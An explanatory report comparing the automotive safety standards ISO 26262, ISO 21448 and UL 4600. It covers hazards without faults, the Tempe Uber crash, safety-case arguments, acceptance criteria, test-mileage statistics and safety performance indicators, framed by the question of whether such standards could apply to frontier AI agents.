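# How UL 4600, ISO 21448 and academic autonomy assurance frameworks differ, and whether they could guide the regulation of frontier AI agents

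## What an assurance standard for an autonomous system has to settle

An assurance standard for an autonomous system sets out how a developer can show that a machine acting without a human operator is safe enough to use. Railways, aviation and nuclear power have long had similar standards for conventional equipment. Those for driverless vehicles date mostly from 2019 onwards, and regulators now face the question of whether the same methods could work for frontier AI agents. A frontier AI agent is built on one of the most capable general-purpose models and uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent asked to repair a program, for example, may read the files, write and run code, look things up online and try again when a test fails, without anyone approving each step.

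A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers designed the system. After one of Uber's test cars was in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the US National Transportation Safety Board described the cars' fairly simple ODD in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber limited the cars to 45 mph, to urban and rural roads other than highways, and to weather without heavy rain or snow. It set no limit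 on lighting. The software would not engage outside the routes Uber had mapped, but the person in the driver's seat had to monitor the weather.

### ISO 26262 and the search for faults

Carmakers already had a safety standard when driverless cars came along. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and updated in 2018, adapts a general industrial standard to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It covers functional safety, and the vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), limits the whole series to hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour". That volume defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault.

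Engineers who follow the standard begin by listing hazards and rating each one on three scales. Severity runs from no injuries to injuries the victim may not survive. Exposure measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would matter. Controllability measures how well the people involved, usually the driver, can avoid the harm by reacting in time. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D, which determines how rigorous the development must be, including the tests, reviews and documents required. Combinations that fall below A are labeled QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures under the standard.

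In this scheme, a malfunction's rating depends heavily on how well the driver can control it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, in which a malfunction with the worst severity and the highest exposure is rated ASIL D if the driver can hardly control it, but only ASIL B if control is simple. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, expect some systems to move to higher levels as automation grows, because drivers will be less able to help.

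A higher level adds rigour against faults but does little where no fault exists. The Qualcomm engineers give the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering. In their ISO 26262 analysis, the engineers rated unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. When they analysed the same feature for shortfalls in performance, they found that someone could be severely injured and that the situation needed further risk assessment.

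### Working as built and still missing the pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, traced the difficulty with learned components to the specification. ISO 26262 has developers write complete safety requirements, refine them in stages into a design and then code, and check each stage against the previous one. But nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a pedestrian. People grasp the category partly through examples, which is why developers train a network to recognise it. The training set cannot replace the missing specification, which would cover every case that fits its terms, including those nobody has seen. A training set is finite, may not represent real street conditions, and tends to contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety.

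Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of ISO 26262 this makes unusable. They counted the verification and testing methods that still apply, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each kind still apply, even if engineers can understand the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable network, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A neural pedestrian detector typically has both problems. Research on interpreting networks has advanced since 2018 and may have reduced the loss from unreadability, but the missing specification is a separate problem.

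The Tempe crash shows how an autonomous system can fail without a fault. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars was driving itself at about 44 mph towards a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the end. Its label for her changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, but was never pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It first placed her fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay on emergency braking to guard against false alarms, and relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator had been looking down towards her phone. The woman died,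 and the system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and traced several contributing causes to Uber's inadequate safety culture, so perception error alone does not explain the crash. Still, a safety analysis confined to malfunctions would have found little wrong with that car, and the human fallback, on which the ASIL ratings depend heavily, was not watching the road. Programmers also chose the rule that discarded the tracking history, so written software can fall short without malfunctioning too, although learned components make the problem worse.

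Production cars give similar results on test tracks. The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) records that cars avoided 60% of impacts with pedestrians in night-time trials, up from none in 2019. High-visibility clothing helped some models at night but made others fail to detect the pedestrian. *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025) reports trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which a Subaru Forester hit the dummy once, while a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit it in 84% and 88% of runs. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips, a failure triggered by the pedestrian's clothing rather than by a fault in the car.

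ISO is revising the standard. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from the American safety-testing company, forecast a third edition for 2027 with artificial intelligence among its topics. The change may be modest, because the draft of Part 8 that national bodies began voting on on 14 October 2026, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, still has a scope that covers malfunctioning behaviour and expressly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when it has no faults.

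### The safety case and its diagrams

If following a prescribed process cannot show that a system is safe, the developer has to make a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO 26262 already calls for a safety case, but according to Salay and Czarnecki, developers mainly use it to argue that they followed the standard's process rigorously enough. For an autonomous system, the argument must also address how the system behaves in the world.

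The smallest useful safety argument has three lines. Here is one for an imaginary delivery robot:

- Claim: the robot will stop for people who step in front of it on the campus footpaths.
- Reason: its detector finds a person early enough for the brakes to work at its top speed of 6 km/h.
- Evidence: in 5,000 staged crossings, by day and by night, the robot stopped every time.

Real safety cases run to hundreds of claims, and gaps between them are hard to see in prose. Many engineers therefore draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group, defines the symbols. Claims, called "goals", are drawn as rectangles, and pieces of evidence, called "solutions", as circles. A parallelogram holds a "strategy",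 which briefly explains how lower claims together support a higher one. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and they may never form a loop, since a claim must not end up supporting itself.

In the robot's diagram, the top rectangle would hold the claim about stopping. The reason is also a claim that needs support, so it would go in a second rectangle below, with the test records in a circle underneath. A side box marked as context would specify the ODD, including the footpaths and the top speed. An oval marked with the letter A would hold an assumption, perhaps that people on campus step out much as the actors did in the trials.

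Assumptions need close review because GSN defines them as statements that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. In one example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, the strategy is to argue that the developers have eliminated all hazards, on the assumption that they have identified all the credible ones. If they missed one, the system could still be dangerous even if everything below that strategy were sound. The group acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram lets reviewers see where to challenge the argument, and the group recommends that they argue against the case as well as read it.

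### Three questions for every framework

Engineers could write a well-organized safety argument for almost any machine. Frameworks differ in how much they require of the argument's contents, and three questions make those differences clear.

A standard that covers learned components has to settle what counts as good evidence about training and test data, and when that evidence goes out of date. ISO 26262 assumes that software has a complete specification, which a trained network lacks. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that adapting a pre-trained model to a new task also changes its weights, so any earlier proof about its behaviour no longer holds. The paper concludes that assurance has to rest on data, including data from operation.

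An assurance standard has to settle how to find hazards. The search for malfunctions is limited, because a car has a known set of parts and each can fail in a limited number of ways, but there is no such limit on hazards that come from the surroundings. The woman in Tempe was crossing where the software gave pedestrians no explicit goal, a hazard that checking the car's parts for failures would not have revealed. Since no method can guarantee a complete list, the standard also has to settle what is required when operation reveals a hazard that the developers missed.

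The standard needs an acceptance criterion, which is a stated test for whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 mostly avoids putting a number on software errors and assumes that adequately rigorous development will reduce the risk far enough. The acceptable level of risk is harder to leave implicit when a detector has a measurable error rate. If the robot's 5,000 crossings were independent and typical of real ones, a perfect record would support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 1,700. On a campus where 200 people a day step in front of the robot, a rate just under that limit would still mean a missed person roughly every eight days. Somebody has to judge whether the harm this could cause at walking pace is tolerable, and record that judgement.

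### Standards, guidance and law

The documents that address these questions carry different kinds of authority. Standards bodies publish voluntary standards, which companies follow because their customers, insurers or lawyers want them to. ISO, a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, issues ISO 26262; ISO 21448, on hazards that arise when nothing has broken; and ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL Standards & Engagement, an American nonprofit, issues UL 4600, which covers what a safety case for a driverless product must contain.

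Academic guidance has no formal standing, and its influence depends on whether engineers and assessors find it useful. Researchers at the University of York wrote AMLAS, a step-by-step method for assuring a learned component such as a pedestrian detector, and SACE, which deals with a whole autonomous system in its environment. SCSC-153, practitioner guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, has much the same status.

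Standards are not binding in themselves, but they can have legal effects. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes that standard's legal relevance in the United States and the European Union as indirect. The standard was not itself law, and at the time there were few or no court precedents on the consequences of ignoring it. A court may consult a standard when deciding what a careful manufacturer would have done, and a legislature can make one mandatory by citing it. The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving, from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body under the UN Economic Commission for Europe, has direct legal force in countries that apply it. A manufacturer seeking approval under it in those countries must produce a safety case.

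## ISO 21448: hazards that arise when nothing has broken

ISO 21448 covers the hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out, those that arise when a car works exactly as its engineers built it. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Work on the standard began in 2016. The first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional document that ISO must make a full standard or withdraw within six years. The 54-page document dealt mainly with driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation, where the driver must watch the road throughout.

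The full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is about three times as long and covers every level up to 5, at which a car can drive itself anywhere. ISO also added a clause on monitoring cars once customers are using them. The standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, such as fixing a false hand to the steering wheel to fool a sensor. It covers misuse a manufacturer could foresee, such as a driver no longer paying attention.

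ISO is at an early stage of revising the standard. It marked the 2022 edition for revision on 14 October 2025 and began studying a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026. The scope has not changed so far. German rules on autonomous vehicles already accept compliance with ISO 21448 as enough for a state-of-the-art safety assessment, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023).

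### From low sun to an injury

Imagine a car with automatic emergency braking heading west on a clear winter afternoon. The sun is low and straight ahead, and glare washes out part of the camera image. The detector misses a pedestrian crossing the road, so the car does not brake, and it injures her.

ISO 21448 has a term for each step in this sequence. The low sun is a triggering condition, which turns a weakness in the design into hazardous behaviour. The weakness is a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance when nothing has broken. Here the camera and detector perform too poorly in glare. The insufficiency could also lie in the specification, if it didn't require the car to cope with a low sun. Failing to brake is the hazardous behaviour, and with a pedestrian in the car's path it becomes a hazardous event. The injury is the harm. The standard does not count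 property damage as harm.

Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on the term. Inferring the meaning from the standard's diagrams makes the definitions circular. The researchers suggest defining hazardous behaviour as "behaviour which can lead to a hazard", and "hazard" as a potential source of harm. Until ISO defines the term, two manufacturers could count different events as hazardous behaviour and report different rates for similar cars.

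The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they make the car behave hazardously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses at noon and the car brakes | Area 2: tests have shown that the car misses pedestrians in low sun |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unusual scene that nobody listed, which the car handles well | Area 3: the car misses pedestrians in low sun and nobody has noticed |

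Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes this as moving hazards between areas. Discovering the glare problem moves it from area 3 to area 2, and fixing it moves it to area 1. Area 3 is the hard one because developers cannot count the scenarios they have not thought of, and can only estimate what is left from how often new ones turn up. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but sets no limits on the number or likelihood of remaining hazardous scenarios.

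### The process, clause by clause

Clauses 5 to 13 set out the work. Under Clause 5, engineers describe what the function should do and how they have designed it, including the known limits of its sensors. Under Clause 6, they look for hazardous behaviour of the whole car, such as failing to brake or braking for no reason, and evaluate the risk. They extend this search beyond the ODD.

The evaluation is coarser than in ISO 26262. Engineers still consider severity and controllability, but only as yes-or-no questions. They can set a behaviour aside if people can generally control it or if it causes no harm. Failing to brake for a pedestrian meets neither condition, so they can't set it aside. They assign no ASIL, and they ignore exposure at this stage. Putze and colleagues call this a regression from ISO 26262 and object that ISO gives no general reason for it. One advantage of ignoring exposure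 is that nobody can drop a dangerous situation early on by calling it rare.

Clause 6 also has developers set acceptance criteria for any remaining risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) identifies this as a binding requirement of the standard.

Under Clause 7, the engineers look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. They can start from the camera and identify what would interfere with it, such as glare, fog or dirt on the lens. They can also start from the failure to brake and work back to its possible causes. At the end of this step, they have to show that the risk is below the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario creates an unreasonable risk for specific road users.

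If they cannot show both, they change the design under Clause 8. For low sun, they might add a radar, limit the car's speed in glare or return control to the driver. They then go back to Clause 5, because a change can introduce new hazards. The added radar might, for instance, make the car brake for metal signs.

Once the design looks sound, the engineers write a test strategy under Clause 9. Clause 10 covers known scenarios. The engineers check sensing, planning and actuation separately, then test the whole car, perhaps by driving it towards dummies at many sun angles. Under Clause 11, they look for scenarios that nobody has listed, mostly by driving long distances on real roads. Clause 12 is a review of this evidence that ends in a recommendation on whether to release the system. Under Clause 13, the manufacturer monitors the cars in use and checks whether the actual risk matches the estimate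 it made before release.

Little of this is strictly mandatory. Putze and colleagues found that the word "shall", which marks a requirement, appears only in the short, abstract statement of objectives that opens each clause. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require a company to quantify any risk. Both careful and careless companies could claim to follow the standard, and a reviewer would have to read their arguments closely to tell them apart.

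### How much risk is acceptable

ISO 21448 lets the developer choose an acceptance criterion but lists four principles that can justify one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the data that each principle requires.

GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", compares the new system with what is already on the road. The baseline may be an established system, such as last year's emergency braking, or human drivers, as measured by national crash statistics. The data are fairly easy to find, but the first system of its kind has no close predecessor, and matching a poor predecessor is weak evidence of safety.

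Positive risk balance requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links its use for automated driving to the German Ethics Commission's June 2017 recommendations, and describes the test as performing statistically better than human drivers. ISO's worked example seems to follow the same logic. An emergency braking system sometimes stops a car for no reason, and the car behind may hit it. In this example, unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions human drivers cause. Betschinske and colleagues read this as a positive risk balance, since the system may not cause more collisions than it could prevent.

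The overall balance of risk can improve while one group faces more danger. A car might save many of its own occupants and still hit more pedestrians in low sun than human drivers would. The Clause 7 condition about specific road users guards against this, but only if somebody has noticed the problem.

Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the developer keeps reducing risk until the next measure would cost far more than the added safety is worth. There is no fixed target, so the acceptable risk falls as technology gets cheaper. A car that matches its predecessor, and so passes under GAMAB, could still fail under ALARP if the manufacturer left out an inexpensive radar that would fix the glare problem.

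Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die, which is older children. A new technology may add only a small fraction to that rate. This sets an absolute limit that does not depend on how well people drive or how much a radar costs.

Developers may use other principles too. Betschinske and colleagues know of only one, "effectively no fleet incidents".

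### Turning a criterion into a validation target

An acceptance criterion describes how much harm is tolerable, but engineers also need a test that the vehicle can pass or fail. ISO calls the pass mark a validation target. The simplest kind is a distance the vehicle must drive without a particular event.

Suppose that deaths happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per mile. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare and independent events, the probability of driving m miles without a death is e^(−rm). A car that is only just unacceptable could still get through the test by luck, so the engineers choose a small probability α for that outcome and set the distance to match:

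e^(−rm) = α, so m = −ln(α) / r

Rearranged, the same equation gives r = −ln(α) / m, the highest death rate that remains plausible after m miles without a death. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3.00. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* puts the American benchmark for human drivers at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse would therefore take about 275 million miles without a death (3.00 / 0.0000000109).

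*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) calculates that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged much more than 1.3 million autonomous miles. Showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers would take the same fleet over 200 years, based on the 5 billion miles that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes to RAND, the American research organisation where Kalra worked. That paper also criticises RAND and others for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few, but this criticism does not apply to the 275 million miles, which follow directly from the Poisson formula.

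Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale. Ten thousand cars could cover the distance needed in six weeks, but a company with that many driverless cars on public roads has in effect already released them.

ISO's guidance includes a way to shorten the test by counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm. Suppose the criterion for the low-sun car is at most one pedestrian injury per 100 million miles, and call each time the detector loses a pedestrian a lapse. Suppose also that the pedestrian is in the car's path in one lapse out of ten, that nobody can avoid the collision in half of those cases, and that four collisions in five cause an injury. One lapse in 25 then ends in an injury, so the car may have at most one lapse per 4 million miles. To show this at 95% confidence, the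 engineers would need 12 million miles without a lapse, compared with 300 million without an injury.

They can also estimate separately how often the trigger occurs and how often the system fails to respond correctly. If traffic data show that the car meets a pedestrian in low sun at most once per 1,000 miles, the detector can miss up to one such pedestrian in 4,000 and still meet the target. About 14,800 staged encounters without a miss would support that miss rate at 97.5% confidence. If the traffic estimate also has 97.5% confidence, the combined result holds at 95% or better. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend this kind of division generally, with a separate target for each class of scenario.

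The saving depends on the fractions. Putze and colleagues criticise ISO's example for treating them as known from field data, when many of them depend on the system. For example, a robotaxi that often drives west on commuter roads in the evening meets low sun far more often than the average car. ISO's example also includes only one hazardous behaviour that leads to the harm. In practice, rain, darkness and reflective clothing could each lead to the same injury, so assessors have to add their risks together before comparing the total with the criterion.

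The required mileage also depends on the confidence level, for which ISO 21448 sets no minimum. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's own example uses 67%. At that level, 275 million miles would fall to about 100 million with no change to the car.

### Rare events, software updates and unrepresentative miles

Safe cars would also often fail the zero-death test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing, a car twice as safe 22%, and a car ten times as safe 74%. If a death occurs, the company cannot simply keep driving until the average looks better. Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending a failed test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. A company that wants to allow for one death has to decide that in advance and plan for about 435 million miles. The test limits the chance of accepting a bad system, but passing it does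 not establish how safe the car is.

The car would also have to stay the same for the whole test. With monthly software updates, the fleet of 100 would go through about 150 versions in twelve and a half years. Betschinske and colleagues warn that small changes can alter a system's behaviour enough that earlier results no longer represent it. Replaying recorded sensor data through the new software helps when only the software has changed. A new camera, or the old one in a different position, can change what the detector receives, so that the recordings no longer match the car.

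Test miles have to resemble those that customers will drive. A million miles driven around midday would not show how a car handles low sun. ISO 21448 allows developers to choose harder routes, but they would then have to work out what the results imply for ordinary driving. Statisticians can do this with importance sampling, which weights each result by how common its conditions are in normal use. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that applied it to road tests. A route involves too many factors, from the bends to the weather, for anyone to assign the weights with confidence.

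### What simulation and scenario tests can add

Engineers can simulate a scene a thousand times, with the sun at any angle. Betschinske and colleagues describe how De Gelder and colleagues use such simulations to estimate risk. The method is to list the scenarios in the ODD, estimate how often each occurs per hour of driving, simulate the car's response and add up the expected number of undesired events. The estimate relies on good traffic data. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that several of the standard's objectives require or recommend such data.

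The method covers only the scenarios on its list. Testers won't simulate low sun if they haven't thought of it, so the method helps far more with area 2 than with area 3. Simulated cameras are also imperfect and may get details such as glare inside a lens wrong. Test tracks use real cameras but have much simpler surroundings than a street. Testers also usually assume that a car which copes at two nearby sun angles will cope at the angles in between, but research has shown that this kind of assumption does not always hold.

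Near misses are another source of evidence because they happen often enough to measure, while collisions are rare. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, can estimate the frequency of collisions from that of near misses. Betschinske and colleagues report studies in which this method gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics after much less driving than counting collisions would require. The estimates varied with how the researchers measured closeness to a collision.

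Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it. The car supplier Continental funded the work and would presumably gain from cheaper tests, which makes the conclusion more credible. Road driving remains the main way to encounter unexpected conditions, while simulation and track tests are better for measuring how the car handles conditions engineers already know about.

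### Little guidance on learned components

One way ISO 21448 suits learned components is that engineers can measure how often a detector misses people and compare the result with an acceptance criterion, without first writing the complete definition of a pedestrian that ISO 26262 would need. The introduction to the 2022 edition names machine learning as an area where these hazards are particularly relevant, and the scope table lists the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

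The standard gives much less help with building and checking such a component. None of the main clauses has a heading on training or data. The guidance is in Annex D, which is informative, so a company can ignore it and still claim to follow the standard. The part on machine learning takes up about six pages in the draft of the 2022 edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021). The 2019 version had about two pages, on training done before the car is in use. ISO later addressed training data in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

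Engineers have therefore had to work out the details for themselves. Henriksson and colleagues started from the hazard that a neural network may give a confident answer about an image unlike anything in its training data. They argued that the SOTIF process should lead to a requirement for a supervisor, a second program that rejects unfamiliar images. They tested three supervisors on four image-recognition networks trained on small photographs. When they set the supervisors to reject 95% of unfamiliar photographs from one collection, the supervisors also rejected between 46% and 72% of the familiar ones. In a car, that many false alarms would make the function close to useless. The networks were small and the photographs were not of roads, so the figures do not apply to a modern car. But ISO 21448 guides an engineer only as far as identifying the hazard and naming a remedy, and the experiment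 shows that this can leave most of the technical problem unsolved.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) examines how researchers have used the standard, drawing on 51 papers from 2018 to 2023 selected from just over 1,000 search results. The main difficulties were unknown scenarios, the limits of sensors, the complexity of the systems and the behaviour of the people using them. Many of the proposed methods had not been tested in the real world, including a framework for monitoring whether a car was still within its ODD. A method for emergency braking was based on a single use case. Work on machine learning included SMIRK, a demonstration braking system for pedestrians, whose developers combined ISO 21448 with AMLAS.

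Patel and colleagues also found no shared criteria for judging whether SOTIF measures work, and warned that different evaluators could reach inconsistent results. Their review covers published research, so manufacturers may have stronger unpublished evidence. Outsiders cannot check this unless the manufacturer discloses its safety case.

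## UL 4600: what a safety case for a driverless product must contain

Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer follows a process and collects evidence. UL 4600 specifies what the safety case built from such evidence must cover. It applies to cars, trucks and other mobile machines that operate without human supervision, and it leaves their design and testing to the developer. "We're standardizing the safety case," the standard's lead technical contributor, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

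The project began with a talk on driverless vehicles that Mike Wagner gave at a UL event on 26 April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash. Wagner ran Edge Case Research, where Koopman was chief technology officer. Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, then began discussing a possible standard with Wagner, and Koopman wrote the original proposal. A panel of 31 experts approved the text after hundreds of comments. The panel's members came from Uber, carmakers, insurers, universities, the US Department of Transportation and a consumer group. UL published the 281-page first edition on 1 April 2020.

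The second edition followed on 15 March 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* lists changes to the rules on safety cases, sensors and object tracking. UL had also been preparing a separate standard for driverless trucks, but the panel decided that trucks and cars were similar enough to share one. The third edition, published on 17 March 2023, added trucking examples. In 2020 UL expected to update the standard about once a year, but the third edition is still the latest. UL's catalogue entry, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), marks it as the most recent, and the publisher's web page on autonomous vehicles mentioned no later edition in November 2026.

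The scope statement of UL 4600 excludes whether a person can reliably supervise the car or take over from it (UL, 2023). If a car is supposed to give its driver ten seconds' notice before handing over control, the standard covers a failure to give more than six, but not whether ten is enough. It also excludes road tests of prototypes to the extent that the safety argument relies on a person watching the road. A safety case under UL 4600 would therefore have examined the software in Uber's test car, but not whether Uber could count on the operator to pay attention.

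The scope is otherwise broad. The "item" that the safety case describes can include remote servers, roadside infrastructure and maintenance, because a vehicle's safety may depend on them. But the standard requires little for cybersecurity beyond a security plan.

### Clauses and prompt elements

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the structure of UL 4600. Chapters 5 to 17 set out the content of the safety case in numbered clauses, each of which is a requirement. Lists under the clauses give prompt elements, the more detailed points that the case should address. Each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. A fifth label, pitfall, marks known mistakes.

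The grades let UL include good practice without making all of it compulsory. Under one clause, for example, the developer must reduce the risks of software updates, and a required prompt in that clause concerns updating the measurements used to monitor safety. Measuring the company's safety culture is only highly recommended.

Many prompts describe situations a development team might overlook, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre marks on a freshly laid black road. Koopman calls these "Did you think of that?" items. In one of the longer examples in the scope statement, a car is the first to park in an unmarked field, among cows and hay bales. In another, a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire, and injured people are trying to hail robotaxis to take them to hospital.

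UL requires developers to consider every prompt, though the vehicle does not have to handle every situation. Developers must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, often by excluding the situation from the ODD, and then argue that the exclusion is itself safe. UL gives the example of a company that excludes snow. Unforecast snow could still fall during a trip, so the company argues that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane. It must also show, with evidence, that snow is rare enough locally for the risk from these stops to be acceptable. A company that excludes unpaved roads must likewise explain how it will quickly identify paved roads that have temporarily lost their markings during resurfacing.

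This rule covers a task that human drivers used to perform. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that safety engineers have often relied on the operator to keep a machine within its limits, as a pilot does by avoiding a storm. Without an operator, the vehicle has to recognise that it has left its ODD and respond safely.

UL 4600 lets developers choose how to find hazards. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a hazard log and accepted any reasonable way of compiling it. The standard's lists of prompts add experience from outside the company, but UL expects developers to extend them for their own product and calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

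### Evidence about learned components

A developer using a learned component has to make specific claims about it and support them. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the draft the panel voted on, which had sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. One required claim was that perception works acceptably well. The evidence had to include at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses real objects) and the false positive rate (how often it reports objects that are not there). The draft did not prescribe how to test perception, and UL sets no pass mark for either rate.

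A low overall error rate can hide a serious gap. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing, so that the car fails to recognise a construction worker as a person. If one pedestrian in 200 wears yellow, a detector that misses everyone in yellow and nobody else has a false negative rate of just 0.5%.

The third edition's scope includes the effects of inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or biased data, including training data, test data and field reports. The shortage of yellow clothing would make the training data incomplete, and an image of a worker labelled as a traffic cone would make them incorrect. The developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable despite such flaws. The scope also covers misleading sensor data, such as a camera image washed out by low sun.

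To support such claims, developers have to decide how much data is enough and which groups of pedestrians to measure separately. As with ISO 21448, they do not need a complete definition of a pedestrian.

UL 4600's clause on updates applies to retrained components. The standard also requires developers to link monitoring data to the component version that produced them. Otherwise, developers could count a year of good results from one detector in favour of its replacement.

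### How a measurement reopens the argument

Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are the measurements used for monitoring. Each SPI has a threshold and is attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

Suppose the company that excluded snow expected at most two snow stops a year across its fleet. It could count the stops and set the threshold at two. A third stop would show that snow was not as rare as the company had claimed, even if nobody had hit the stationary car. Ratiu and colleagues say the engineers should then look for the cause, which might be a poor forecasting service, and work out how much the risk has risen. They should correct the safety case and, if necessary, restrict the vehicles. For instance, the company could keep its cars in the depot on cold days, and in an extreme case it might have to ground the fleet.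 In the longer term, it could collect images of snow and retrain the detector.

A count of snow stops is a leading indicator because it can give warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely solely on lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes.

UL 4600 allows for substantial uncertainty about whether the risk is reasonable at release, and its SPIs reflect this. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 21448 expects the risk to be reasonable by then, although it also provides for monitoring afterwards. They worry about hazards that are individually very rare but also very numerous. If there were 10,000 kinds of surprise, and a car met each of them once in 100 million miles, it would meet a surprise about once every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing would reveal about 100 of them, nearly all different. Fixing every one would reduce the rate of surprises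 by only about 1%, so the company would have to keep looking for more after release.

An SPI can show that a claim is false, but not that it is true. Two snow stops in a year might just mean a mild winter. Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, list other weaknesses. A large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and a warning may come too late to prevent harm. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a crash happens and no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold, the set failed to give warning and needs to change, though this would improve the indicators only after the crash.

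### The developer decides what "safe" means

UL 4600 sets no numerical limit on risk. It defines a product as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" as good enough to achieve the overall level of risk determined in the safety case. Koopman and Widen conclude that whoever writes the safety case is responsible for defining "safe" and showing that the product meets the definition. UL treats the level of risk that society should accept as a question of policy and ethics, outside the standard's scope.

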